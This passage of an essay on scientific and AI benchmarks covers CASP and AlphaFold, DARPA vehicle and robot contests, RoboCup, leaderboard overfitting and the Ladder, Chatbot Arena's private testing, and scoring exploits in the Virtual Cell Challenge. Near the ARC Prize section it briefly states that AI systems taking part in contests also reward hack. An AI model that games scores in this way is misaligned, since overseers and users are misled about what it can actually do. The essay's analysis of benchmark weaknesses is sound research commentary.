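The result was so good that it made the assessors suspicious. At a meeting in August 2020, when they knew DeepMind only as group 427, one of them said the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's laboratory had a membrane protein whose structure nobody could have leaked, because the laboratory had failed for almost a decade to work it out from X-ray data. Starting from group 427's prediction, the laboratory solved the structure readily. Other groups' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help much. Solving the structure also tested the prediction in real use, and CASP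 counts four structures that laboratories solved in that round with AlphaFold 2's help.

### Did CASP cause the breakthrough?

DeepMind was an outsider to biology and could have chosen another problem. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi reports that its head, Demis Hassabis, said the company likes well-defined problems with clear objectives and metrics. Few scientific problems are like that, but protein structure prediction had a public leaderboard every two years. CASP was probably not the only attraction. NIGMS, the US agency that funded CASP, adds in *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration* (2021) that AlphaFold's developers took some inspiration from watching people play Foldit, a computer game about folding proteins.

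CASP also made the result believable. AlQuraishi thinks DeepMind's 2018 results would have been much less convincing without it, and the history of postdiction supports this.

But CASP ran in much the same form throughout the slow years, so a trusted test was not enough to produce fast progress. AlphaFold 2 learned from the PDB's structures, which laboratories had spent decades and billions of dollars of public money producing. It compared sequences from databases that had grown enormously. Its attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than others, came from language processing, and training took several weeks on 128 of Google's AI chips.

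There is some direct evidence that the data matter. In 2018 AlQuraishi noticed that methods using evolutionary data had improved since 2016 even where nobody had changed them, apparently because more sequences were available. AI agents still depend on the same resources. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026), coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and far worse without it.

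Predictions of the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, have also been tested blind, in a series called RNA-Puzzles and, since 2022, in CASP. Researchers have applied deep learning to RNA too, but the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. In that year's CASP, deep learning did no better on RNA than traditional methods, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. They think the shortage of data is the most likely reason, although RNA may also be harder to predict. Blind tests have also covered predictions of how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. A series of contests called D3R tested these between 2016 and 2019, and the best results in the 2024 CASP were no better than the typical best result in those contests.

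CASP may even have slowed the field in one respect. AlQuraishi complains that research groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each round ended, so the field learned from its results only once every two years. Before the 2018 round, Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict distances between residues but used a simple program to turn them into a structure, while Yang Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but fed it cruder information. AlQuraishi believes that the two together might have rivalled AlphaFold. DeepMind's team of about ten could combine such ideas immediately. But DeepMind explained its method at the 2018 conference, and by 2020 other groups had overtaken the original AlphaFold.

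The ranking was also a poor guide to which ideas would succeed later. AlQuraishi's own 2018 entry was a single network trained end to end, from sequence to finished structure. CASP's software rejected its raw predictions because some of the angles were physically impossible, and the repaired entry did badly. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 used end-to-end training with much richer input, and Lupas and colleagues consider this training an important part of its success. The organisers also misjudged how predictions would reach atomic accuracy. In 2008 they had added a category for refining rough predictions, assuming that the last step would need physics. In 2020 no refined prediction came close to what AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

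We can only guess how much sooner the breakthrough came because of CASP, but AlQuraishi's forecasts help a little. In 2018 he did not expect most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. The second-best group in 2020 was about where he had expected the whole field to be in 2022. If he was right, the same competition and databases would have led to a similar result without DeepMind, but several years later. CASP deserves credit for some of those years to the extent that it attracted DeepMind. It also built the research community whose methods DeepMind started from, but it did not supply the data or the computing power.

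### After single proteins

Once AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the original problem, CASP moved to harder ones. The first was protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. In 2022 entrants adapted AlphaFold's methods to these, and the main score for the contacts between chains almost doubled. The 2024 round, CASP16, was less encouraging:

| Category | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 | Almost no gain since 2022, probably because scores are near the limit |
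| Protein complexes | 40 | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| RNA | 42 | Almost all predictions poor without a template |
| Position of a bound small molecule | 229 | Best entrant 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | 10 | Five partial successes, only one of high accuracy |

The figure for complexes comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* describes RNA structure prediction as stuck in a "pre-AlphaFold era". Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that things "seem to have stalled".

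Two results for small molecules, or *ligands*, were surprising. First, AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor system, scored 0.80, well above every entrant, when Gilson and colleagues ran it on the same targets afterwards. Entrants could not have used it this way because the version then open to the public handled only a few ligands. Second, ranking the molecules by weight predicted binding strength almost as well as the best entrant did. The best entrant's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the measured ranking, and measurement error would limit even a perfect method to about 0.73. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not help, so the weakness was in how they estimated strength.

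For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers asked laboratories for proteins on which current methods fail. Their rule of thumb was that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can produce a good structure for it. Choosing targets this way directs effort to unsolved problems, but like the MiniSat rule in SAT solving, it exaggerates a new method's lead over the old one. Average scores may also fall even if methods have improved.

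At the CASP17 conference in Rome, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Xinhua news agency, that the team's system runs several prediction programs and selects from their results. They give rankings but no accuracy scores, and first place alone doesn't show whether the plateau is over.

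CASP's funding has become less secure. NIGMS supported it with a research grant, but according to a forum post by boboviz (2025), Moult told the news outlet STAT in July 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about 12 months. CASP's website still names NIGMS as its sponsor in 2026. Taking money from the most successful entrant creates a conflict of interest. Blind targets and anonymous assessment protect the scores fairly well, but a funder could still influence the choice of categories.

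### Blind tests and fixed test sets

A blind round is slow and depends on what laboratories are working on. The alternative is to test models on structures that are already public but newer than their training data. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark for ligand prediction, does this with 2,600 protein–ligand complexes. It also records how closely each complex resembles anything in the training data, so researchers can examine familiar and unfamiliar cases separately. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) summarises the finding that models which predict a protein and its ligand together have largely memorised how ligands sit in proteins.

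Even recent models do poorly on the least familiar complexes. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives results for 90 ligands in such complexes. The most confident prediction was successful for 26 of them with AlphaFold 3, and for 25, 19 and 14 with three other standard models.

The targets help explain why AlphaFold 3 nevertheless scored so well on the CASP16 ligands. All but one of the 229 came from four well-studied proteins, and 189 came from a single enzyme. The companies had kept the answers secret, but the PDB already held many structures of the same proteins with other ligands. Hiding an answer stops entrants from copying it, but a model may still have seen many similar problems. AlphaFold 3 also predicted the one target without any similar structure in the PDB almost perfectly, but a single case is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar targets.

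One difficulty with fixed sets is deciding what counts as newer than the training data, since the PDB may release a structure long after a laboratory deposits it. To keep training data out of its comparison of several models, *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 Runs N' Poses systems that laboratories had deposited by the cut-off date of 30 September 2021 but that the PDB released later.

It is also hard to know which kind of similarity matters. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) uses three measures of similarity for Runs N' Poses, one for proteins, one for ligands, and the benchmark's own. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of binding strength, accuracy depended on how familiar the protein's family was, while similarity between ligands made no significant difference. If that holds for other models, a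 test set that excludes familiar ligands but not familiar proteins will still overstate how well those models do on new drug targets.

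## Testing on a physical course: robotics challenges

A program can score a predicted protein structure in moments, but scoring a robot requires running it in a physical environment. Its builders can do much of the testing in simulation, although a simulator contains only the effects its programmers thought to include. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, lists effects that their own models of simple robots got wrong, including dust, humidity, leaking hydraulic oil, hot motors and feet that slip on landing. A physical course includes these effects even if nobody anticipated them.

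A physical trial also tests the whole machine, at a place and time its builders did not choose. In *Robot Competitions*, Behnke complains of "proof by video", in which a laboratory films its robot on the laboratory's own premises, doing a task the laboratory chose. One filmed success doesn't show that the robot usually succeeds, or that it would cope with slightly less controlled conditions.

The drawback is cost. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it had spent $9.8 million, including the prize, on a 2005 contest in whose final 23 vehicles drove one route once, or more than $400,000 per finalist. Physical trials are therefore few, and a course covers only a small sample of the situations a robot will meet in use.

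### Three races for driverless vehicles

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Urmson recalls in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that the National Research Council judged this goal unachievable in 2002. DARPA responded with a race, the Grand Challenge. Vehicles had to follow a prescribed desert route in under ten hours without remote control, and the fastest would win the whole prize. DARPA gave the teams no research money for the first two races, so they had to find sponsors.

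The table combines DARPA's figures with those in Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, an account by the team that won the third race:

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 52 miles of streets with traffic |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5 | 6, three of them with human help |
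| Winner's time | – | 6 h 53 min | 4 h 10 min |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

In 2004 the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. DARPA announced a second race the next day, and 195 teams applied. DARPA cut the field to 23 by watching videos, visiting teams and running a qualifying event on a racetrack.

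The organisers treated the 2005 route as a hidden test. They closed the area to teams in July and revealed the exact route two hours before each start. They supplied it as a list of satellite-navigation points with a speed limit and permitted width for each stretch, so a vehicle only had to work out how to stay on the road and avoid obstacles. Vehicles didn't have to handle moving obstacles either. The organisers paused a Carnegie Mellon vehicle before Stanley, the Stanford vehicle that won, overtook it.

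Stanley's lasers could detect drivable ground only a short way ahead. Its software treated more distant areas in the camera image as drivable if they looked like the ground the lasers had just found drivable. This let Stanley plan further ahead and drive faster than it could with lasers alone. Stanley's team, like Carnegie Mellon's, had driven hundreds of kilometres through similar terrain before the race.

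The best distance rose nineteenfold in 19 months, from seven miles to 132, but distance is an odd measure of progress because one bad bend can end a run, and the two courses differed. A better sign of progress is that, by DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 finalists beat the best distance of 2004. The count of five finishers is slightly generous, since DARPA's report credits only four vehicles with finishing inside the time limit. The fifth, a 15-ton truck called TerraMax, stopped at sunset and resumed in the morning, and its average speed of 10.2 miles per hour implies about 13 hours of driving.

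The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a disused air force base in California. Vehicles had to obey traffic rules while sharing the roads with each other and about 50 cars driven by people. Teams received a digital map of the roads the day before the race and a list of checkpoints on race day. DARPA converted driving errors into time penalties, so a vehicle could not win on speed alone.

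A physical course can expose faults in positioning, sensing and planning, as it did with Boss, the winner from Carnegie Mellon. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) report in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that a giant television screen near the start jammed Boss's satellite navigation. In qualifying, Boss had mistaken a cloud of dust for a solid obstacle. During the race, a bug left a phantom car in its planning system after the real one had driven off, so Boss made a U-turn and drove 2.7 km further than necessary. The team had already driven more than 3,000 km in testing and rehearsed over 250 traffic situations. It had also noticed how easy it was to "teach to the test" with such a list, and had added sessions in which human drivers did whatever they liked around the vehicle.

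The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or dense traffic. It was also far too short to test safety well. The three vehicles that finished without help covered about 156 miles in total. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, even 156 flawless miles would have shown only that such a vehicle probably fails less often than about once every 52 miles.

### From the races to driverless taxis

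Google started its driverless car project, which later became Waymo, in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. They included Chris Urmson, the technical director of the Boss team, and Anthony Levandowski. Levandowski had competed against Thrun in 2005 with a self-driving motorcycle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google’s First Self-Driving Car*. Shift Magazine (2019) traces other firms to the races. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, had helped build a pickup truck for the 2004 race as a student.

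Google took over methods as well as people from the races. Urmson names detailed maps, machine learning and dense lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). Team DAD, from the people behind Velodyne, brought a rotating lidar with 64 lasers to the 2005 race and came twelfth, after 26 miles. Two years later, a Velodyne unit with 64 lasers was the main sensor on Boss. Team DAD's lidar was one of the most influential ideas in the 2005 race, but no one could have predicted that from the ranking, much as no one could have predicted the future of end-to-end training from CASP's 2018 ranking.

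Deployment took much longer than the races suggested. Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous but when and where people could buy them. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. The service has since grown quickly, reaching 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In that month alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

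It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the races, and DARPA (2014) concedes that their effects are not easy to quantify. By 1997, before the races, a car that steered with a neural network and used radar to monitor the road ahead had driven thousands of miles. But Urmson recalls that much of the research faded after a successful demonstration that year, as funding moved to military work and carmakers slowly turned the results into driver aids. The races revived the field, brought future colleagues together and showed that a vehicle could drive itself for hours. Google then funded the work during a recession in which General Motors, Carnegie Mellon's main corporate sponsor, went bankrupt. Most of the testimony about the races' influence comes from people who ran or entered them, but the list of early Google employees is also strong evidence of that influence.

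Atkeson and colleagues complain that driverless car companies were hiring every student who knew about robot perception, and they expect this to delay progress in the rest of robotics.

### Eight tasks in one hour

DARPA next tried the same approach on robots for disaster response. It held the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Sources disagree about the number of entrants. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* counts 24 robots, and *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Crowe, 2015) uses both 23 and 24. The organisers' figure of 23, given in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (Pippine, Strauss and colleagues, 2017), is the most reliable.

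Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Human operators guided the robots from a distance over a connection that DARPA deliberately degraded. A team whose robot fell could pick it up for a ten-minute penalty. Each team had one attempt on each of two days, and the better one counted.

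Three robots completed all eight tasks. DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean team KAIST, finished in 44 minutes 28 seconds and won $2 million. The robot from the American institute IHMC took 50 minutes 26 seconds, and CHIMP, from Carnegie Mellon, took 55 minutes 15 seconds. Many of the others fell, and videos of the falls drew far more attention than the results.

Popular Science called the event a failure, and its best evidence is how far the tasks had shrunk since DARPA announced them in 2012. Only opening the door survived intact. These are some of the others:

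| Announced in 2012 | Required in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Get into a vehicle and drive it | Drive a vehicle after the team has put the robot in it |
| Find the right valve among several | Turn the only valve on the course |
| Reconnect a hose | Pull a switch, or move a plug held in place by magnets |
| Climb a ladder | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete wall | Cut a small hole in a wall |

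Pippine and colleagues acknowledge the temptation to make rules easier, since an event looks more successful if more teams finish. But easier rules can lower what the teams achieve.

Still, the finals were harder than the trial round of December 2013. In the trials, robots had up to 30 minutes for each task, drew power through a cord and wore a safety line that caught them when they fell. In the finals, eighteen months later, they had one hour for the whole course, ran on batteries and had no safety line. Crowe adds, quoting a reader's comment, that no robot in the world could have completed the course three years earlier. Popular Science itself points out that the 2004 desert race had looked just as feeble. The robots had improved a good deal, though on a course very different from a disaster site.

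### Why the robots fell

Atkeson and colleagues, who had entered a robot, thought the videos had taught people little more than that robots fall down. They asked the teams to report what had gone wrong. The reports were voluntary, and teams may not see or admit all their mistakes, but the reports contain much that the scores don't.

The most common weakness was operator error. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but concluded that it was the operators. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, though hurrying did cause trouble for the operators.

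Robots also failed because the course differed slightly from the replicas on which teams had practised. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with. A Japanese robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. IHMC, MIT and Atkeson's own team all had software bugs that they had not found despite extensive testing in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course.

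The course encouraged some of this fragility. Teams knew the door handle, the type of valve and the model of vehicle in advance, so most gave their robot a single plan for each task. DRC-Hubo rolled around on wheels built into its knees, which worked very well because the floors were flat and had little debris. Atkeson and colleagues consider it an open question which mix of wheels and legs would suit the rubble of a collapsed building. The flat floors were therefore probably a benchmark artefact that helped DRC-Hubo win.

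Scoring the better of two runs also did too little to penalize robots that needed people to pick them up, which are useless in places too dangerous for people. By Atkeson and colleagues' count, only two of the teams that attempted every task, CHIMP's and their own, had robots that would have got through both days without such a rescue. Neither team won, and Atkeson's did not reach the top three. CHIMP was the only robot that fell and got up by itself. Atkeson and his colleagues have a stake in the scoring, but the rule they propose is sensible. If DARPA had scored the worse run, or disqualified any robot that needed physical help, teams would have had a much stronger reason to build robots that could survive a fall.

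### RoboCup and the argument over experiments

DARPA could only guess how hard to make each course, but a yearly contest can adjust the difficulty over time. RoboCup has held robot football tournaments since 1997, with the aim that robots will beat the human world champions by 2050. Its organisers make the rules harder as robots improve. They have removed the walls that kept robots on the pitch and the coloured markers that robots used to work out where they were, and they have enlarged the pitches. These changes play the same role as the fresh formulas in SAT solving, and each one also brings the test closer to real football. Opponents improve too, so the test gets harder even when the rules stay the same.

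Testing on a physical course doesn't always work. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) describes a league of small wheeled robots in which success depended on special kicking devices and on a bar that holds the ball against the robot as it turns. Human football has nothing like these devices, but they were easier to develop than good team play. Teams influence the rules, and those that have invested in a device don't want it banned. The devices also make the games fast and fun to watch. In RoboCup's 2005 rescue contest, a robot scored several times for one victim if it detected the person with several kinds of sensor, so teams added sensors.

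Anderson and colleagues helped run a rival contest, HuroCup, designed so that such devices bring no overall advantage. The same humanoid robot has to enter eight events, including a sprint, weight lifting, basketball and a climbing wall, and the organisers add up the scores. A strong throwing motor helps in basketball but makes the robot heavier for everything else. In 2004, about half the teams began to use infra-red sensors to detect obstacles. The organisers at first responded by adding holes and gates, which the sensors can't easily detect, instead of banning the sensors. Fewer teams then used them. Changing the test this way is slower than a ban, but it also works against tricks the organisers haven't noticed.

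Researchers disagree about whether such contests count as experiments. Behnke calls them "ideal benchmarks" because every team faces the same task under the same conditions, and argues that Team Osaka's third overall win in a row among humanoid robots shows that the results aren't just luck. But Behnke also admits that a result reflects the whole system. If a robot plays badly, the cause could be its vision, its decisions or a single motor, and the score doesn't show which. Anderson and colleagues similarly point out that the cause of an obvious public failure may be unclear.

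In the Robotics Challenge, two teams that included Carnegie Mellon disagreed about why one team's robot, CHIMP, had fallen while the other's two-legged robot, supposedly less stable, had not. One explanation was that CHIMP's operators had aimed for speed and the other team had not. The robots, software and operators also differed, so the results were not enough to determine the cause. Giving teams the same hardware removes one of these differences. Several teams in 2015 used Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics. IHMC came second with it while others did much worse, which suggests that software and operators mattered a great deal. Even so, individual Atlas robots broke down every few hours or days, and in different ways.

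A physical contest therefore measures complete systems well but tests their individual parts poorly. Behnke proposes testing components separately and requiring winners to publish a detailed technical description. DARPA required such papers from all its 2005 entrants.

### The same task in a slightly different scene

Many recent robots use a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network learns these movements from recorded demonstrations rather than following a plan that engineers wrote for each task. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. By 2025 the leading models were succeeding on more than 90% of its standard tasks.

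The scenes in the standard test closely resemble those in the demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions and the surroundings, and success rates fell to as low as 0%. Some models made the same grasping movement even after *LIBERO-PRO* replaced the target with an unrelated object, and their output stayed the same when the instruction was nonsense. They had apparently memorised which movements go with each scene. That was enough on the standard test, because the scene alone was sufficient to identify the task.

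These results concern models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better. Moving the benchmark from a simulator to a real kitchen would not fix the problem by itself. If a laboratory records its demonstrations and tests the robot at the same table, the friction and the motors are real, but the robot can still succeed by repeating what it has memorised. To prevent this, testers have to change the layout between the demonstrations and the test, for example by moving a cup.

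## Reusing a test and exploiting its score

Organisers can create a new instance of some tests just by moving a cup. New laboratory measurements or labelled pictures are expensive, so organisers often score many entries on the same hidden instances. Entrants who see their scores can keep whatever did best on those instances, which is partly a matter of luck. New instances fix that problem, but they don't fix a bad scoring formula, which lets entrants gain points on any instances without getting better at the task.

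### The best of 200 equal entries

Suppose that 200 entries would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and the organisers score them on 1,000 questions. Each score varies by chance around 70%, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points

If the entries' errors are independent, the highest of 200 scores will be on average about 2.75 standard errors, or 4 points, above the true level, so the winner will score about 74%. Even though nobody cheated, the winner will score only about 70% on 1,000 new questions.

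Extra entries make this only slightly worse. With 2,000 entries, the winner would score about 75%. Extra questions help more. With 4,000 questions, the best of 200 entries would score about 72%.

The damage is much greater if entrants use their scores to build the next entry. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose an entrant submits 200 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About 100 of them will score above 50%, by a little over one point on average. The entrant then submits a final sheet with the majority answer of those 100 to each question. The vote combines their small advantages, so the final sheet will score about 60% on the test, compared with about 54% for the best single random sheet, but it will score only about 50% on new questions.

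### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell entrants less about their scores. The organisers choose a margin, say one percentage point, and compute each new entry's score privately. If the score beats the best posted one by more than the margin, they post it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise they repeat the old best. If the best posted score is 72%, an entry that scores 72.8% gets "72%" and one that scores 73.4% gets "73%". Someone who submits random answer sheets mostly gets the same number back, and so can't tell which sheets to keep.

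For *k* entries and *n* questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the posted best score will, with high probability, differ from the true performance of the best entry by no more than a constant times

(log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3)

The number of entries appears only inside the logarithm, so even a huge number raises the bound only slightly. But the bound is loose. For 200 entries and 1,000 questions, the expression is 0.23, or 23 percentage points, before multiplying by the constant. That is too large to be reassuring on a test of that size.

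The Ladder also doesn't remove all of the ordinary luck. If the posted best is 70% and the margin is three points, about four of the 200 equal entries will still beat that score by the required margin by chance. A wide margin hides small real improvements too, and much of the progress in speech recognition came from such improvements. Organisers therefore still need fresh instances for the final ranking. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts machine-learning contests, uses a simpler method. It uses one part of the hidden test for the live leaderboard and another part to decide the prizes, and entrants get no scores on the second part until the end.

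### Why reuse did less harm than expected

Kaggle's split between live and final scores lets researchers measure the harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues' retests of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in the same year supported the same conclusion.

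One reason is that programs trained on the same data tend to get the same pictures wrong, as Mania and colleagues (2019) showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If all 200 entries made the same mistakes, they would get the same score, and picking the highest would not inflate the result. Real improvements were also large compared with the noise, about 26 points against one in the ImageNet retest.

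Entrants also didn't behave like Blum and Hardt's attacker. Most of them presumably tried changes they had some reason to believe in and built on the ones that clearly helped, which is roughly what the Ladder enforces. But these points apply to past contests, not to tests in general. Luck would still largely decide the winner on a small test with many near-equal entries, and it might also do so when a program tries thousands of variants and keeps every tiny gain.

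### Testing in private and publishing the best

The best-of-many calculation requires the number of attempts, which an outsider may not know. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Meta tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good versions would score, on average, about two standard errors above its true level.

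The companies with the most models on Arena also received the most data from it. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain came from tuning to the kind of question and the voters' taste, not from luck.

The site's operators replied that nobody was treated unfairly, because any company was free to submit more models. That answers a complaint about access, but not the statistical one. Scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after its release would remove the luck but not the tuning. Readers could judge the tuning better if the site published how many versions each company had tried.

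### A formula that rewarded exaggeration

The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025 had a hidden test but still ran into trouble because of its scoring formula. The organiser was the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation unrelated to ARC Prize, the puzzle contest discussed below. Entrants predicted how the activity of some 18,000 genes in human stem cells changes when researchers turn one gene down. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a purpose-made data set of about 300,000 cells and 300 target genes. According to the news site BiopharmaTrend, 150 of the target genes were for training, 50 for the live leaderboard and 100 for the final test.

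The score combined three measures:

- The differential expression score (DES) is the share of the genes that really changed which the prediction also picks out.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) compares the predicted change for one target gene with the measured changes for all of them. It is 1 if the right one is the closest and about 0.5 for a random guess.
- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured activity over all genes.

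The organisers rescaled each of the three measures so that a simple baseline, the average response in the training data, got 0 and a perfect prediction got 1. Then they averaged the three scores. An entry that did worse than the baseline on one measure got 0 for that measure instead of a negative number.

That floor mattered a great deal because almost every entry did worse than the baseline on MAE. Once an entry was below the baseline, further errors in the size of its predicted changes did not lower its score, so teams could concentrate on the other two measures. The blogger nathanlapierre731428 explains in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that the baseline is hard to beat on MAE because it predicts large changes only for genes that respond to almost anything. Another blogger, gmdbioinformatics, objected in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that averaging over 18,000 genes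 also adds a lot of noise from genes with weak or erratic activity.

PDS rewarded large errors of size. Its distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all genes. Take an invented case with two genes, in which the true change for target A is (4, 1) and for target B is (1, −1). A model predicts (1, 0.5) for A, which has about the right direction but is too small. Multiplying the prediction by ten gives this:

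| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Closest | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | B | 1.75 |
| (10, 5) | 10 | 15 | A | 5 |

The exaggerated prediction is almost three times as far from the truth, but it now gets full marks on PDS.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, work out why this happens in general. Let *p* be the predicted change for one gene, *t* the measured change and *c* the multiplier. When *c* is large,

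|*cp* − *t*| = *c*|*p*| − sign(*p*) × *t*

The term *c*|*p*| is the same for every target the prediction is compared with, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on whether the prediction has the right sign for each gene, with more weight on genes that changed a lot.

The effect is large on real data. Liu and colleagues used measurements from a different cell line to predict 115 of the contest's training targets. The predictions' PDS was barely above 0.5 with the contest's distance measure, but nearly 0.8 when the team compared only directions. Their team came third in the contest with a statistical model whose last step multiplied the predictions by a factor chosen to suit PDS.

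Liu and colleagues deny that scaling is hacking and call it an inherent property of such distances. The Arc Institute largely agrees, adding that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on DES. But Turbine, a company that entered, says in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) that scaled predictions scored better without necessarily being more correct. Both views have some merit. Scaling can't create knowledge of the right direction, so it rewarded models that already had some. The organisers, however, had asked whether a model could replace the experiment, and a biologist who read the scaled numbers as predicted gene activity would be badly misled.

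The entrant lcmchris recalls that the PDS scoring program also had a simpler fault, a misplaced absolute-value operation that made it ignore the direction of changes until the organisers fixed the error during the contest.

### What the organisers changed

Simple methods did well. Turbine's entry, which used a kind of regression first described in 1970, led the live leaderboard for a while and finished 15th among the more than 300 teams that made final submissions. Turbine's explanation is that the cells within one experiment are nearly alike, so 300,000 cells amount to about 300 useful data points, too few for a complex model to outperform a simple one. The winners, from BioMap Research, also reported that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines on DES and MAE, and they gave their neural network simple statistics from the training data as extra input.

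The ranking also depended on the relative weight of the measures. The second-placed team designed its model around the observation that PDS counted for roughly twice as much as DES. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* by claudiachu99, an entrant describes a method that improved DES to 0.239 but had a lower total score than an earlier attempt because its PDS stayed near chance.

The Arc Institute noticed during the contest that MAE no longer affected the leaderboard. It thought changing the formula midway would be unfair, so it added a $100,000 Generalist Prize, equal to the first-place prize. It ranked the 50 best final entries on seven measures and gave the prize to Altos Labs for the best average rank. This was a sensible but partial fix, because the institute still used the original formula to choose the 50 candidates, and Turbine found that predictions of averages scored unexpectedly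 well on one of the four added measures.

The organisers went further for 2026, announcing that the challenge would use six measures, provide no training set and include six cell lines whose responses entrants had never seen, with three reserved for the final test (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). The new cell lines bring the task closer to real use, because biologists most need predictions for cells they can't experiment on. Adding measures makes exploitation harder only if the measures have different weaknesses. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), which describes an entry to the new round, notes that common measures in this field can reward predicting the response that all interventions share. Turbine would rather test these models on outcomes users care about, such as whether the cells survive.

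*Reward hacking* means raising a score in a way the score's designers did not intend, and AI systems that take part in contests do it too.

### ARC Prize and familiar puzzles

ARC Prize had less trouble with its scoring formula because an answer to one of its original puzzles is either right or wrong. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it correctly to a new grid within two attempts. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles in 2019, gave each one a different rule so that nobody could prepare for it.

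The contest has run every year since 2024. ARC Prize (2024) counted 1,430 teams in the first round. The best score on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, rose from 33% to 55.5% during that round. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the winner scored 24.03%. To protect against reuse of the test, the organisers score entries on one set of 120 puzzles during the contest and on another, fully private set of 120 at the end.

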